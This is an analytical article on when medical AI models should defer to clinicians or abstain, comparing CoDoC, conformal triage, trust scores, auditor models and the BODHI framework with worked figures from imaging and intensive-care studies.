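Since CoDoC uses only the score, a hospital can add it to a commercial model whose workings are secret and which regulators have approved in a fixed form. But using only the score also makes CoDoC cruder than the rule Mozannar and Sontag derived, which uses a patient's whole record to compare the model with the clinician. CoDoC handles two women with a score of 0.25 the same way, even if one of them has dense breast tissue that radiologists find hard to read. Manufacturers can also change how the model is trained. *TRUST* (2026), for example, builds the cut-off for dismissing a mammogram into the training.

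### Results for mammograms

The main test used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In the UK, two readers assess each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle any disagreement. CoDoC could defer either to this double reading or to the first reader alone.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
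|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

(Both CoDoC rows use settings that favour specificity. Other settings found more cancers and raised more false alarms.)

Dvijotham and colleagues report that, compared with double reading, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The specificities in the table imply a somewhat smaller but still useful cut in false positives of about 20%, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer.

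The last row is less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this arrangement as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. But it would have found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. They counted sensitivity as maintained if their tests could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points, or about 21 cancers here. A screening programme might well want a stricter standard.

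CoDoC also worked with another developer's model and mammograms from New York, where one radiologist normally reads each scan. Specificity rose from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, and radiologists had 53% fewer scans to read. The test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, though, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means CoDoC missed one. DeepMind says CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred training examples. In screening, a few hundred ordinary mammograms might include only a handful of cancers, so a hospital would have to collect far more mammograms or add cancer cases.

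A limit based on scores can also help a vulnerable group without a rule specific to that group. In the English data, the model's specificity for women over 70 was much worse than the first reader's. CoDoC sent these women's scans to a radiologist more often, although it had no information about age, and this recovered much of the lost specificity. It still didn't outperform the reader in this group, so an exclusion rule sending every woman over 70 to a radiologist might have produced fewer false alarms, but radiologists would have had more scans to read.

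All these figures come from historical records and simulated workflows, so CoDoC's output did not affect which scans radiologists read or which women were sent home. The radiologists whose readings CoDoC used had been reading an ordinary mix of cases, and they might perform differently if they read only deferred ones.

Some evidence from routine care, including a Swedish randomized trial, supports related arrangements. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports on a German study of 463,094 women, 260,739 of whom had AI-supported screening. The software picks out mammograms that look normal. It also alerts radiologists if it finds something suspicious in a scan they have judged normal. Screening with the software detected more cancers without an appreciable rise in recalls. But the 119 radiologists chose when to use it, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected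 the results.

### When deferring to radiologists doesn't help

For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide who needed Xpert, a genetic test of sputum that costs much more than reading an X-ray. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had independently read all the X-rays, and everyone had taken the Xpert test, so the correct answers were known.

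CoDoC reduced false positives by roughly 5% to 15% for three of the five systems, while sensitivity stayed about the same. It deferred one case in every three or four to a radiologist. For the two best systems, it did not significantly improve on the model alone.

To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained it on the same cases they used to test it. Even then, it barely beat the two models. The radiologists were markedly worse overall, and there was no range of scores in which deferring to them would have gained much. A hospital could run the same check before introducing deferral, because if a rule trained on the test cases doesn't help, no limit based on that model's score will.

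However, the check counts only errors about tuberculosis. A radiologist looking for it may also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart, which software built to screen for tuberculosis won't report. The case for keeping radiologists involved may therefore be stronger than these results suggest.

### Choosing thresholds that come with a guarantee

CoDoC is tuned for the best average result and doesn't guarantee accuracy for any particular group of patients. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed to provide such guarantees. It sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, and the model abstains on the uncertain ones. The hospital decides in advance how often the model must be right in the low-risk group (its negative predictive value) and in the high-risk group (its positive predictive value).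 The hospital then uses recent scans from its own patients, called calibration data, to find two thresholds that meet these targets.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that scores head scans for serious abnormalities. The hospital will accept at most 5% abnormal scans in the low-risk group, and it wants to be 95% confident of staying within that limit. It has 800 calibration scans with known diagnoses.

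| Low-risk cut-off | Scans at or below it | Abnormal scans | Observed share | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.10 | 500 | 13 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 | 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.20 | 700 | 40 | 5.7% | 7.4% |

The hospital starts with the strictest cut-off, loosens it until the upper limit passes 5%, and chooses the last cut-off before that, 0.10. At 0.15 the observed share is 3.7%, but with 600 scans the hospital can't rule out a true share above 5%.

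The hospital sets the high-risk threshold in the same way, using the high end of the score range. If five of the 60 scans scoring 0.80 or more are normal, the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is about 17%, so a threshold of 0.80 passes if the hospital accepts at most 20% false alarms. The remaining 240 scans, or 30% of the total, are uncertain. To be 95% confident that both error rates are within their limits, the hospital can require 97.5% confidence for each. Both thresholds in this example would still pass.

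Thresholds chosen this way are guaranteed to meet their targets in at least 95 out of 100 such calibrations. The guarantee holds however the model works, and even a poor model can meet the targets by abstaining on almost every patient. It assumes that calibration data and future patients are exchangeable, which roughly means that a new patient could just as well have been one of the 800. The guarantee applies to each group as a whole, so an individual patient in the low-risk group might still have a 20% chance of a bleed.

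Other conformal methods give each patient a set of plausible diagnoses, and some researchers have accepted the prediction whenever the set contains only one. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) warns against this, because the guarantee that a set contains the correct diagnosis holds on average across all sets, but not necessarily for those with a single diagnosis. Conformal triage avoids this problem because it does not construct sets.

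### What conformal triage did on head scans

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method, conformal triage, at Massachusetts General Hospital with a model built to detect bleeding inside the skull, which also detected other abnormalities such as tumours. They used 9,122 consecutive CT scans, with diagnoses taken from radiologists' reports, and set the thresholds on 3,000 of them. A single cut-off that kept the negative predictive value at 95% produced 233 false positives, and only 55% of the scans it flagged as abnormal were abnormal. Conformal triage produced eight false positives, and 95% of the scans it flagged were abnormal. The uncertain group was 14% of scans according to the paper's summary, but about 5% in its detailed results for the same targets.

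The fall in false positives from 233 to eight is less impressive because true positives fell too. The percentages imply that the single cut-off flagged about 520 scans, including about 285 abnormal ones, while conformal triage flagged about 160, including about 150 abnormal ones. So roughly 130 abnormal scans lost their "high-risk" label. That may be acceptable if they went into the uncertain group and a radiologist read them soon, but a high positive predictive value doesn't ensure that this happens.

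The researchers also tried the thresholds on 827 scans that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience had examined carefully. The target was for 95% of the scans in the low-risk group to be normal, but only 87% to 94% were, depending on how the software combined the scores for a scan's slices. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the calibration data. Routine reports miss some abnormalities, so some scans counted as normal in calibration were not. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with the hospital's labels. If the hospital's radiologists overlook a certain kind of small bleed, a model that also overlooks it will seem safe.

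The researchers compared the calibrated thresholds with a rule an expert had written by hand. The rule called a scan abnormal if at least three slices scored 0.9 or more, normal if at most one slice scored above 0.6, and uncertain otherwise. Of the scans it called abnormal, 92% were abnormal in the carefully labelled set, but only 70% were in the larger set. With calibration, the hospital could correct that drop without asking the expert for a new rule. In the low-risk group, however, the expert's rule was right 94% of the time on the carefully labelled scans, at least as often as the calibrated thresholds.

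### Abstaining on one disease at a time

A chest X-ray can show several diseases, and a model may be sure about one and unsure about another. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* in which a model abstained separately for each of four diseases. It measured uncertainty by entropy. If p is the model's probability that the disease is present, the entropy is

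H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the model is certain. The model withholds its prediction for a disease if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers use calibration data to set either one threshold for all diseases or a separate one for each.

At a coverage of 0.70, meaning the model predicted on 70% of cases, balanced error fell by 25% to 36% on a large public collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. (Balanced error is the average of the error rates among people with and without the disease, so a model can't score well by always predicting "healthy".) The absolute reduction was 0.07 to 0.09. If a reduction of 0.08 was a 30% drop, balanced error fell from about 0.27 to 0.19, so many of the accepted predictions were still wrong. The gains persisted when the researchers tested models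 on X-rays from other sources. These figures cover only the accepted predictions, so they don't measure how well radiologists would have handled the rest.

At a coverage of 0.70, the model withholds 30% of its predictions, but it makes four predictions per X-ray, so radiologists may have to open more than 30% of the X-rays. If abstentions for different diseases were independent, about 76% of X-rays would have at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). Abstentions probably cluster in the same difficult images, which would lower that figure, but a radiologist still has to open an X-ray even if only one disease is in question. The method may be more useful for directing a radiologist's attention than for saving time.

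Entropy can be a poor guide for rare diseases too. Doctors might want to act on a 10% chance of a collapsed lung, so the hard decisions are around p = 0.1. But entropy is highest at p = 0.5, and an entropy threshold of 0.6 would accept every prediction near 0.1. CoDoC doesn't have this problem, because it can defer cases in any range of scores where clinicians have done better than the model.

### Errors the model is sure about

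None of these methods will defer an error if the model's score looks like the scores it gives when it is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports a test in which a model misclassified 34 of 1,000 brain scans. The rule for abstaining was very efficient, since 12 of the 18 predictions it withheld were wrong, but it accepted the other 22 errors.

A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but perhaps not many more if the model was as confident in them as the chest X-ray model that looked for chest tubes. CoDoC can defer cases with high or low scores if old cases show that clinicians do better at those scores. But if the model is right about 98% of the patients in some range of scores and clinicians are right about 95%, CoDoC will accept the model's answer for all of them, including the 2% it gets wrong. Identifying those patients would require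 information beyond the score, such as from an exclusion rule or a second reader.

### When patients or scanners change

A guarantee can also fail when the model and its thresholds stay the same. In the example above, 13 of the 500 low-risk scans were abnormal. Suppose the hospital becomes a regional trauma centre and sees twice as many abnormal scans, with the same spread of scores. The low-risk group would then contain 26 abnormal scans among 513, or 5.1%, which is above the hospital's 5% limit.

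Mehrtens and colleagues showed this kind of failure with tissue slides. They trained a model on slides from three clinics and calibrated it, and the guarantee held for new images from those clinics. It failed when they changed the proportion of images with tumours, and again when they used slides from two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. CoDoC did better than both the model and the radiologists at an American screening centre whose patients the model had never been trained on, but only after the researchers had retrained the gate on several thousand local cases.

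A change in image quality can make even a model's most confident predictions unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images from inside the digestive tract. When the test images resembled the training images, the most confident 25% of predictions were all correct. When the resolution differed, the model detected only 61% of the abnormalities in the 25% of images where it was most confident, and called the rest normal.

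Hospitals will not always notice such changes. If radiologists eventually read the low-risk head scans anyway, as they may when triage only decides the order, each reading also checks the threshold without extra work. If CoDoC clears a mammogram by itself, nobody reads it, and the first sign of a problem may be a cancer that appears a year or two later. Checking a random sample of the accepted cases would reveal the problem sooner, but would use some of the time saved.

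Even when nothing changes, the guarantee may not hold for vulnerable groups. Mehrtens and colleagues give an invented example in which 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black. A method guaranteed to be right 90% of the time could meet that guarantee by being right for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black ones. In their test on skin images, the method met its overall target but fell short for melanoma, where reliability matters more, and exceeded the target for harmless moles. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also found shortfalls in clinically important groups, and proposes a method that improves reliability there without requiring data on sensitive attributes such as ethnicity.

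The direct solution is to calibrate separately for each group, but this can take a lot of data. As with DERM's missed cancers, ruling out an error rate above 5% takes about 60 cases without an error. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, a hospital might have to collect about 6,000 low-risk scans to get that many. Mehrtens and colleagues question whether that much data should go into calibration, since developers could use it to improve the model.

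## Withholding unreliable predictions from hospital records

CoDoC and conformal triage use only a model's score to decide which cases go to a clinician. A hospital committee might also want to consider other factors, such as whether a prediction comes with a sensible explanation. Yu, Collaco and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested a rule that considers more than the score in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (2026). Their premise was that a model with good explanations might be safer to use at 65% confidence than an opaque one at 75%.

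### A trust score that comes down to confidence

The rule gives each prediction a trust score:

T = 0.60C + 0.24E + 0.16S

C is the model's calibrated confidence in the outcome it predicts. If it gives a patient a 20% chance of a long stay, it predicts a short one and C is 0.8. E rates the written explanation, partly by matching its wording against the patient's data and lists of clinical terms. S measures agreement with a few simplified guideline statements. The hospital uses the prediction if T is at least 0.5 + 0.2(1 − E), so better explanations lower the bar. Otherwise a clinician reviews the case. Multiplied out, the condition is

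0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70.

In the main test, a model used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed 72 hours. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database used for the AI Clinician. The model was wrong about 222 of 1,000 test patients. The rule accepted 765 predictions, of which 141 (18.4%) were wrong, and deferred 235, of which 81 (34.5%) were wrong. Deferring 235 patients at random would have left about 170 errors among the accepted predictions, so the rule did pick out harder cases.

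Confidence alone did just as well. Deferring the 235 least confident predictions left 140 errors, and the two rules agreed on 99.4% of patients. They agreed on all patients in 18 other combinations of dataset, outcome and model type, but they could not have disagreed there because the researchers gave every patient the model's average E and S.

E and S made no difference because they hardly varied between patients. A one-standard-deviation difference in confidence moves the left side of the condition by 0.068, compared with 0.005 for E and less than 0.001 for S. E depended mostly on the template that generated the explanations. A small change in how the software filled in missing values raised one model's E from 0.30 to 0.40 and the share of predictions accepted from 52% to 60%, although nobody had tried to improve its explanations.

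Three physicians also rated 50 explanations, and their ratings did not correlate with E. The test was unfair because some explanations described normal temperatures as "fever" and the physicians already knew each patient's outcome. But when Yu and colleagues used patients' outcomes to search for better weights, they found that all the weight went to confidence. They conclude that hospitals could use a review of a model's transparency to help set the error rate they will tolerate from it, but should use calibrated confidence to decide individual cases.

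Deferring cases when the model's confidence is low withholds some correct predictions and misses some errors. The model gave a 94-year-old with normal kidney function and a 59-year-old with severe kidney failure the same 42.7% chance of a long stay. It predicted short stays for both and was wrong about the younger patient. The rule deferred both cases, but it accepted a confident prediction of a short stay for a 77-year-old with normal vital signs, who then stayed longer than 72 hours. The model was confident enough in 64% of its 222 errors for the rule to accept them.

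Yu and colleagues estimate that errors would fall from 222 to 157 if reviewers corrected 80% of the errors among deferred predictions. This assumes that reviewers would overturn none of the 154 correct deferred predictions. They would then be wrong about only 7% of the deferred patients, compared with 34.5% for the model. Deferral would reduce total errors as long as reviewers were wrong about fewer than 34.5% of these patients, but probably by less than the estimate.

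### What a guaranteed error limit costs

The trust score doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, so the researchers also tested confidence thresholds that do, calibrating them on 500 patients much as in conformal triage. If none of the 26 thresholds passes the test for a given error limit, the hospital uses none of the predictions.

| Outcome predicted | Error limit | Average share of predictions accepted |
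|---|---|---|
| Stay over 72 hours, main model | 10% | 0.0% |
| Stay over 72 hours, main model | 15% | 0.7% |
| Stay over 72 hours, main model | 20% | 15.0% |
| Death in hospital, several models | 10% | 86–97% |

The 15.0% is an average over 1,000 random divisions of the test patients. In half of the divisions no threshold passed, and in the rest the model covered about 30% of patients on average. So whether the hospital got a usable tool depended partly on which patients happened to be in the calibration sample.

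Some of this coverage is lost because the hospital must prove that the error rate is below the limit. The trust score's observed error rate of 18.4% was already below 20%, but 500 patients are too few to show that the true rate is too. About 380 of them would have accepted predictions, and the observed error rate among those would have to be about 14% or lower for the threshold to be certified. For an even chance of certifying a threshold whose true error rate is 18.4%, the hospital would need roughly 6,800 calibration patients. More data would not be enough to meet the 10% limit. In another test of the same type of model, a stricter cut-off accepted only 37% of predictions, and 13.2% of those were still wrong.

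The mortality models look much better partly because deaths are rarer than long stays. About 11% of the MIMIC-IV patients died in hospital, so predicting that everyone will survive would be wrong only 11% of the time. In eICU, a database covering about 200 American hospitals, 9.2% died, so the same prediction would meet the 10% limit with full coverage. One model trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU had an overall error rate of about 9.1%, which is hardly better than predicting survival for everyone. Predicting a short stay for everyone would be wrong 32% of the time, so even a 20% limit is demanding for the length-of-stay models. Because the limit counts a missed death and a false alarm equally, a model can meet it with high coverage and still fail to identify the patients who will die.

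### Training a second model to catch the first one's errors

At Vanderbilt University, Brown and colleagues trained separate "auditor" models to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain, and simulated hiding those predictions from doctors. For emergency department patients, the clinical model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The discharge data covered 58,817 patients at Vanderbilt and 363,145 at a Boston hospital, and the triage data covered slightly more at each.

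One auditor used the model's prediction, its uncertainty and the doctor's decision to estimate the chance of an error. Two others used decision trees, one to predict errors and the other to predict high uncertainty.

The study used simulated doctors rather than real ones. Each doctor's initial judgement came from the record, either the urgency score at triage or the decision to admit or discharge. The simulated doctors changed that judgement only if the model predicted something worse. In those cases, they always changed it if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint, and changed it 20% of the time for everyone else. Brown and colleagues based these rules on research into how clinicians respond to computer alerts and on advice from an emergency physician.

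The table shows AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Decision and hospital | Model alone | Doctor alone | Doctor sees every prediction | Doctor with the best auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

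At triage, where the model was better than the doctors, hiding some of its predictions was better than having no model but worse than showing them all. At discharge, where the doctors were better, seeing every prediction made them much worse, and the auditors prevented most or all of that decline. In Boston, however, the doctors would have done better with no model than with an auditor. The last column shows the auditor that worked best in each row, but a hospital would have to pick one in advance.

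The simulated doctors never dismissed a concern because the model predicted a low risk, so hiding predictions could prevent only false alarms. If real doctors sometimes send patients home because of a low-risk prediction, an auditor could do more good than the simulation shows, or more harm if it hides a correct warning. The discharge results also count a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would return if sent home, which is a rough substitute for asking the doctor.

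To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared white patients with everyone else, patients under 50 with older ones, and men with everyone else. For each pair, they averaged the gap in the share of true cases caught and the gap in false-alarm rates. If doctors caught 80% of true cases in one group and 70% in the other, with false-alarm rates of 20% and 24%, the average gap would be 7 percentage points. Using an auditor often produced smaller gaps than showing every prediction. Where the model outperformed the doctors, the gaps with an auditor were also no larger than with doctors alone, and sometimes smaller. Where the doctors did better than the model, they were at least as fair alone as with an auditor.

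This is encouraging, but the measure concerns errors in the final decisions, not how often each group has its predictions withheld. An auditor could hide every prediction for patients over 80 and still score well. The groups are also so broad that the 84-year-old with shortness of breath would be in the same group as a 51-year-old. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of abstention research in general.

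### Who gets deferred

Some patients are much less likely than others to meet a confidence threshold, even when the same threshold applies to everyone. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* explains that risk estimates are less certain for people whose combination of characteristics was rare in the data used to develop the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) therefore argues that deferring uncertain cases to people is far from neutral.

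Suppose a model errs on 25% of the 100 patients in a vulnerable group and 10% of the 900 others, and the hospital accepts only predictions with at least 80% confidence. The effect on the vulnerable group depends on whether the model is less confident about these patients or errs on them just as often when it is confident.

| Patients | Error rate before | Share still given a prediction | Error rate among those |
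|---|---|---|---|
| The 900 others | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| The group, if the model is unsure about them | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| The group, if the model is overconfident about them | 25% | 60% | 30% |

If the model is unsure about the group, the overall error rate falls from 11.5% to 5.0%, but 80 of the group's 100 patients get no prediction, including 56 for whom the model would have been right. If the model is overconfident about the group, the overall error rate still falls, to 6.9%, but the group's error rate rises from 25% to 30%. In both cases, a hospital that looked only at the overall error rate would see an improvement.

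Getting fewer predictions isn't always worse for patients. If clinicians err on 15% of the group's deferred cases, the group's total errors fall from 25 to 13 when the model has low confidence in its predictions for the group and withholds most of them, but only to 24 when the model is overconfident. If clinicians err on 35% of the deferred cases, withholding most of the predictions raises the total to 29.

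Age could produce this pattern in intensive care. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* audits a model that predicts death within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 but 0.853 for those aged 80 or older, 17% of whom died. Many of the older patients probably have risks closer to 50%, where the model is least confident, so a confidence threshold would tend to send them to clinicians more often.

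### Why abstention can fail for rare conditions

In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) describe a model designed to give better-calibrated probabilities for medical images. They write that miscalibration can make abstention "actively harmful" for under-represented conditions, meaning diseases that few patients in the data had, even when the average calibration error looks small. They cite Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), who tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*.

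Lechuga López and colleagues used models to identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays. They withheld predictions with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50%, and averaged the AUROCs from a range of thresholds. The figures below are for MedFuse, their main model.

| Condition | Share of training patients | AUROC, all predictions | Average AUROC with abstention |
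|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45% | 0.718 | 0.755 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Stroke and similar acute conditions | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |

The stroke model performed well before abstention but barely beat chance on the predictions it kept. Using entropy to choose which predictions to withhold probably explains much of this. When only 8% of patients have had a stroke, a 40% estimate is alarming, but its entropy is close to the maximum, so the threshold withholds it early. Estimates of 2% are kept, including those for any stroke patients the model missed. Sending a patient with a 40% estimate to a doctor could be the right decision, but the doctor should see that estimate. The AUROC for heart conduction disorders hardly changed even though they affected only 11% of patients, so rarity isn't the whole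 explanation.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to miscalibration that does not show in the average. For stroke, the average calibration error was 0.9 percentage points, but about 51 points among patients who had had a stroke. Across conditions, a larger error among patients who had the condition was associated with worse results from abstention.

That measure can show large errors even for a well-calibrated model of a rare disease, though. A model that gave everyone an 8% chance of stroke would be perfectly calibrated if 8% had one, yet it would be 92 points off for the patients who did. The large errors may therefore reflect the model's difficulty in telling sick patients from healthy ones as much as miscalibration in the usual sense. Either way, a hospital can't rely on low confidence to reveal the strokes that the model misses, and it can't exclude patients based on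 a disease that nobody has diagnosed.

"Actively harmful" somewhat overstates this evidence. The study used old records from one hospital and measured the quality of the accepted predictions, not what happened to patients after deferral. Lechuga López and colleagues note that the results fall sharply at the strictest thresholds, when almost nobody with the condition is left, so the averages may exaggerate the damage at a threshold a hospital would choose.

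### Remedies that researchers have tested

Lechuga López and colleagues tried three ways to improve MedFuse, whose AUROC with abstention averaged 0.705 across the 25 conditions. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the model's confidence scores by one factor, left the average at 0.705, as expected, since it doesn't change which predictions are least certain. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, and a training method called group-aware priors raised it to 0.729. Both made average calibration worse, and the gains from reweighting were rarely statistically significant for individual conditions. Retraining worked better for Jones and colleagues, but their method needed group labels, which are harder to get for undiagnosed diseases.

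*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes another approach, which adjusts the output of any finished model that produces scores to meet chosen limits on abstention and on disparities between groups. It needs only unlabelled data, meaning data on patients whose outcomes nobody has recorded. Such data is easier to collect, but without outcomes the method can't ensure that predictions are equally accurate in each group. Abstention alone doesn't solve the problem of fairness. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, allowing models to abstain lowered the overall error rate, but methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

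A hospital could also set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests such a method on exam questions and aims to keep every group's error rate within the same limit. Groups with higher error rates then get fewer predictions, so the paper recommends monitoring coverage as well as errors in each group. In the example above, separate thresholds would protect the group about whom the model is overconfident, but might leave them with almost no predictions. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tries to account for differences in reliability between groups without needing to know a new patient's group.

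To avoid penalising small groups, the method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* abstains only when the data contain enough evidence against both possible predictions. A group with very few patients seldom provides that much evidence, so its members usually still get a prediction. In medicine, that could mean relying on a model for patients with a rare combination of diseases because there is too little data to show that the model is wrong. Vandersluis and Savulescu would treat the same lack of data as a reason to withhold the prediction.

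## The MIT-led framework for humble medical AI

BODHI is a framework from an international group led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It usually shows the doctor a doubtful answer along with reasons for doubt, questions for the doctor and, in serious cases, advice to involve a specialist. The auditor models that Brown and colleagues built instead hid doubtful predictions from their simulated doctors. People who talk about "humble AI" in medicine now mostly mean BODHI, though the phrase is several years older. The group's senior researcher is Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive care doctor who also helped create the AI Clinician.

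*Beyond overconfidence* set out the BODHI framework in January 2026, using the name to stand for Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble and Inquiring. In March, Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026) published a test of the framework in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, where BODHI stands for Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive.

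In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), group member Maximin Lange describes the problem the group wanted to solve. They would see a language model give a fluent recommendation about a kind of patient missing from its training data, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

### Confidence, questions and escalation

The Epistemic Virtue Score, developed by Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne, checks whether a model is overconfident. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, the model first evaluates its own certainty, and the score then compares this with the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch.

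This resembles calibration, except that the score applies to a single case before anyone knows the outcome. It also relies on the model's assessment of itself. A model that fails to account for a missing blood test may overrate both its answer and the evidence for it, leaving no mismatch to flag. Lange warns that clinicians who use AI to check AI will end up "cross-checking hallucinations", and the same objection seems to apply to a model that checks itself. A novelty filter would be more independent, and *Beyond overconfidence* calls for software that detects unfamiliar patients.

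Once the system detects a mismatch, it can request the particular test or piece of patient history that would resolve it, which the gates in the earlier cases couldn't do. Adding that information to the record may make the model's next answer good enough to use.

The last part of the framework is escalation by severity. *Beyond overconfidence* plots each case on two axes, complexity (from simple to highly atypical) and stakes (from negligible harm to life-threatening or irreversible harm). High complexity alone triggers questions, while high stakes alone trigger a "humility checkpoint", where the system refers the decision to a person even if the case looks simple. If both are high, the system does both. The checkpoint could therefore catch high-confidence errors that a confidence threshold misses, provided the system identifies the case as high-stakes.

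But we can't tell from a case's severity whether a clinician will do better than the model. Managed Healthcare Executive reports a Pakistani trial in which 58 physicians worked through six written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored higher still, but in about a third of cases the physicians using it outscored it. Those are the cases a hospital would want to escalate, and they need not be the most dangerous ones. A hospital might still want a person to make every life-or-death decision, for accountability.

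### One patient's case

*Beyond overconfidence* opens with a largely fictional system called HECTOR. It analyses the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old patient with fluid retention and wheezing, gives a 72% probability of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), plus or minus 11 points, and flags the patient's history as atypical. The resident, Felix Morales, clicks a button to disagree and see where its prediction is uncertain. HECTOR then highlights a patch in the lower left lung and reports that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

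That disclosure gives reason to doubt the 72% estimate. The range of 61% to 83% shows some uncertainty, but it may be far too narrow for this patient if developers calculated it from younger ones. Felix learns about the training data only because he disagreed with the estimate, and a resident who found 72% plausible might never have clicked to see that information.

The story doesn't cover what happens next, but HECTOR could suggest checking whether the patient's breathing gets worse lying down, or ordering a blood test to help distinguish heart failure from asthma. Since the presentation is atypical and pulmonary oedema can kill, the system should also escalate the case, perhaps to Felix's senior colleague. Both doctors would still see the 72%, which an exclusion rule for patients over 70 would have withheld.

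If the same patient had textbook signs and the model were 97% sure, the January framework would still send the decision to a person because the stakes are high. Arslan and colleagues used a different grid, the Virtue Activation Matrix, to choose the model's response. In the diagram on the project's page, Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the grid's axes are complexity and the model's confidence, although the accompanying text mentions stakes.

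| Case | January framework (complexity and stakes) | Virtue Activation Matrix (complexity and confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, low stakes, model confident | Routine | Proceed and monitor |
| Simple, low stakes, model unsure | Routine | Clarify and review |
| Complex, low stakes, model confident | Ask for more information | Watch and consider alternatives |
| Simple, life-threatening, model confident | Refer to a person | Proceed and monitor |
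| Complex, life-threatening, model unsure | Ask and escalate | Escalate |

So the matrix alone would not escalate a simple but life-threatening case if the model was confident. As a further safeguard, the tested version requires the model to list any red flags that call for escalation, but this works only if the model detects them.

### What changes the wording and what stops a prediction

Arslan and colleagues added BODHI to existing models through written instructions, without retraining them. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes how the model runs twice for each question. On the first run, it classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, identifies missing information, drafts one or two questions and flags anything that needs escalation. On the second, it writes the reply, guided by those notes and the matrix.

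All of this affects what the reply contains but doesn't stop anyone from using it. The group has released a version as free software, and the documentation on its download page, PyPI's *BODHI*, lists no function that withholds an answer. Advice to escalate is a sentence in the reply, so a busy doctor can skip it and act on the rest. In the notation of the worked example, g(x) is 1 for every patient and coverage stays at 100%. *Beyond overconfidence* calls for systems to abstain when stakes are high and confidence is low, but a hospital would have to build that itself, for example with a program that reads the red flags, hides the recommendation and pages a doctor. The software makes this a little easier by keeping the notes from the first run separate from the reply.

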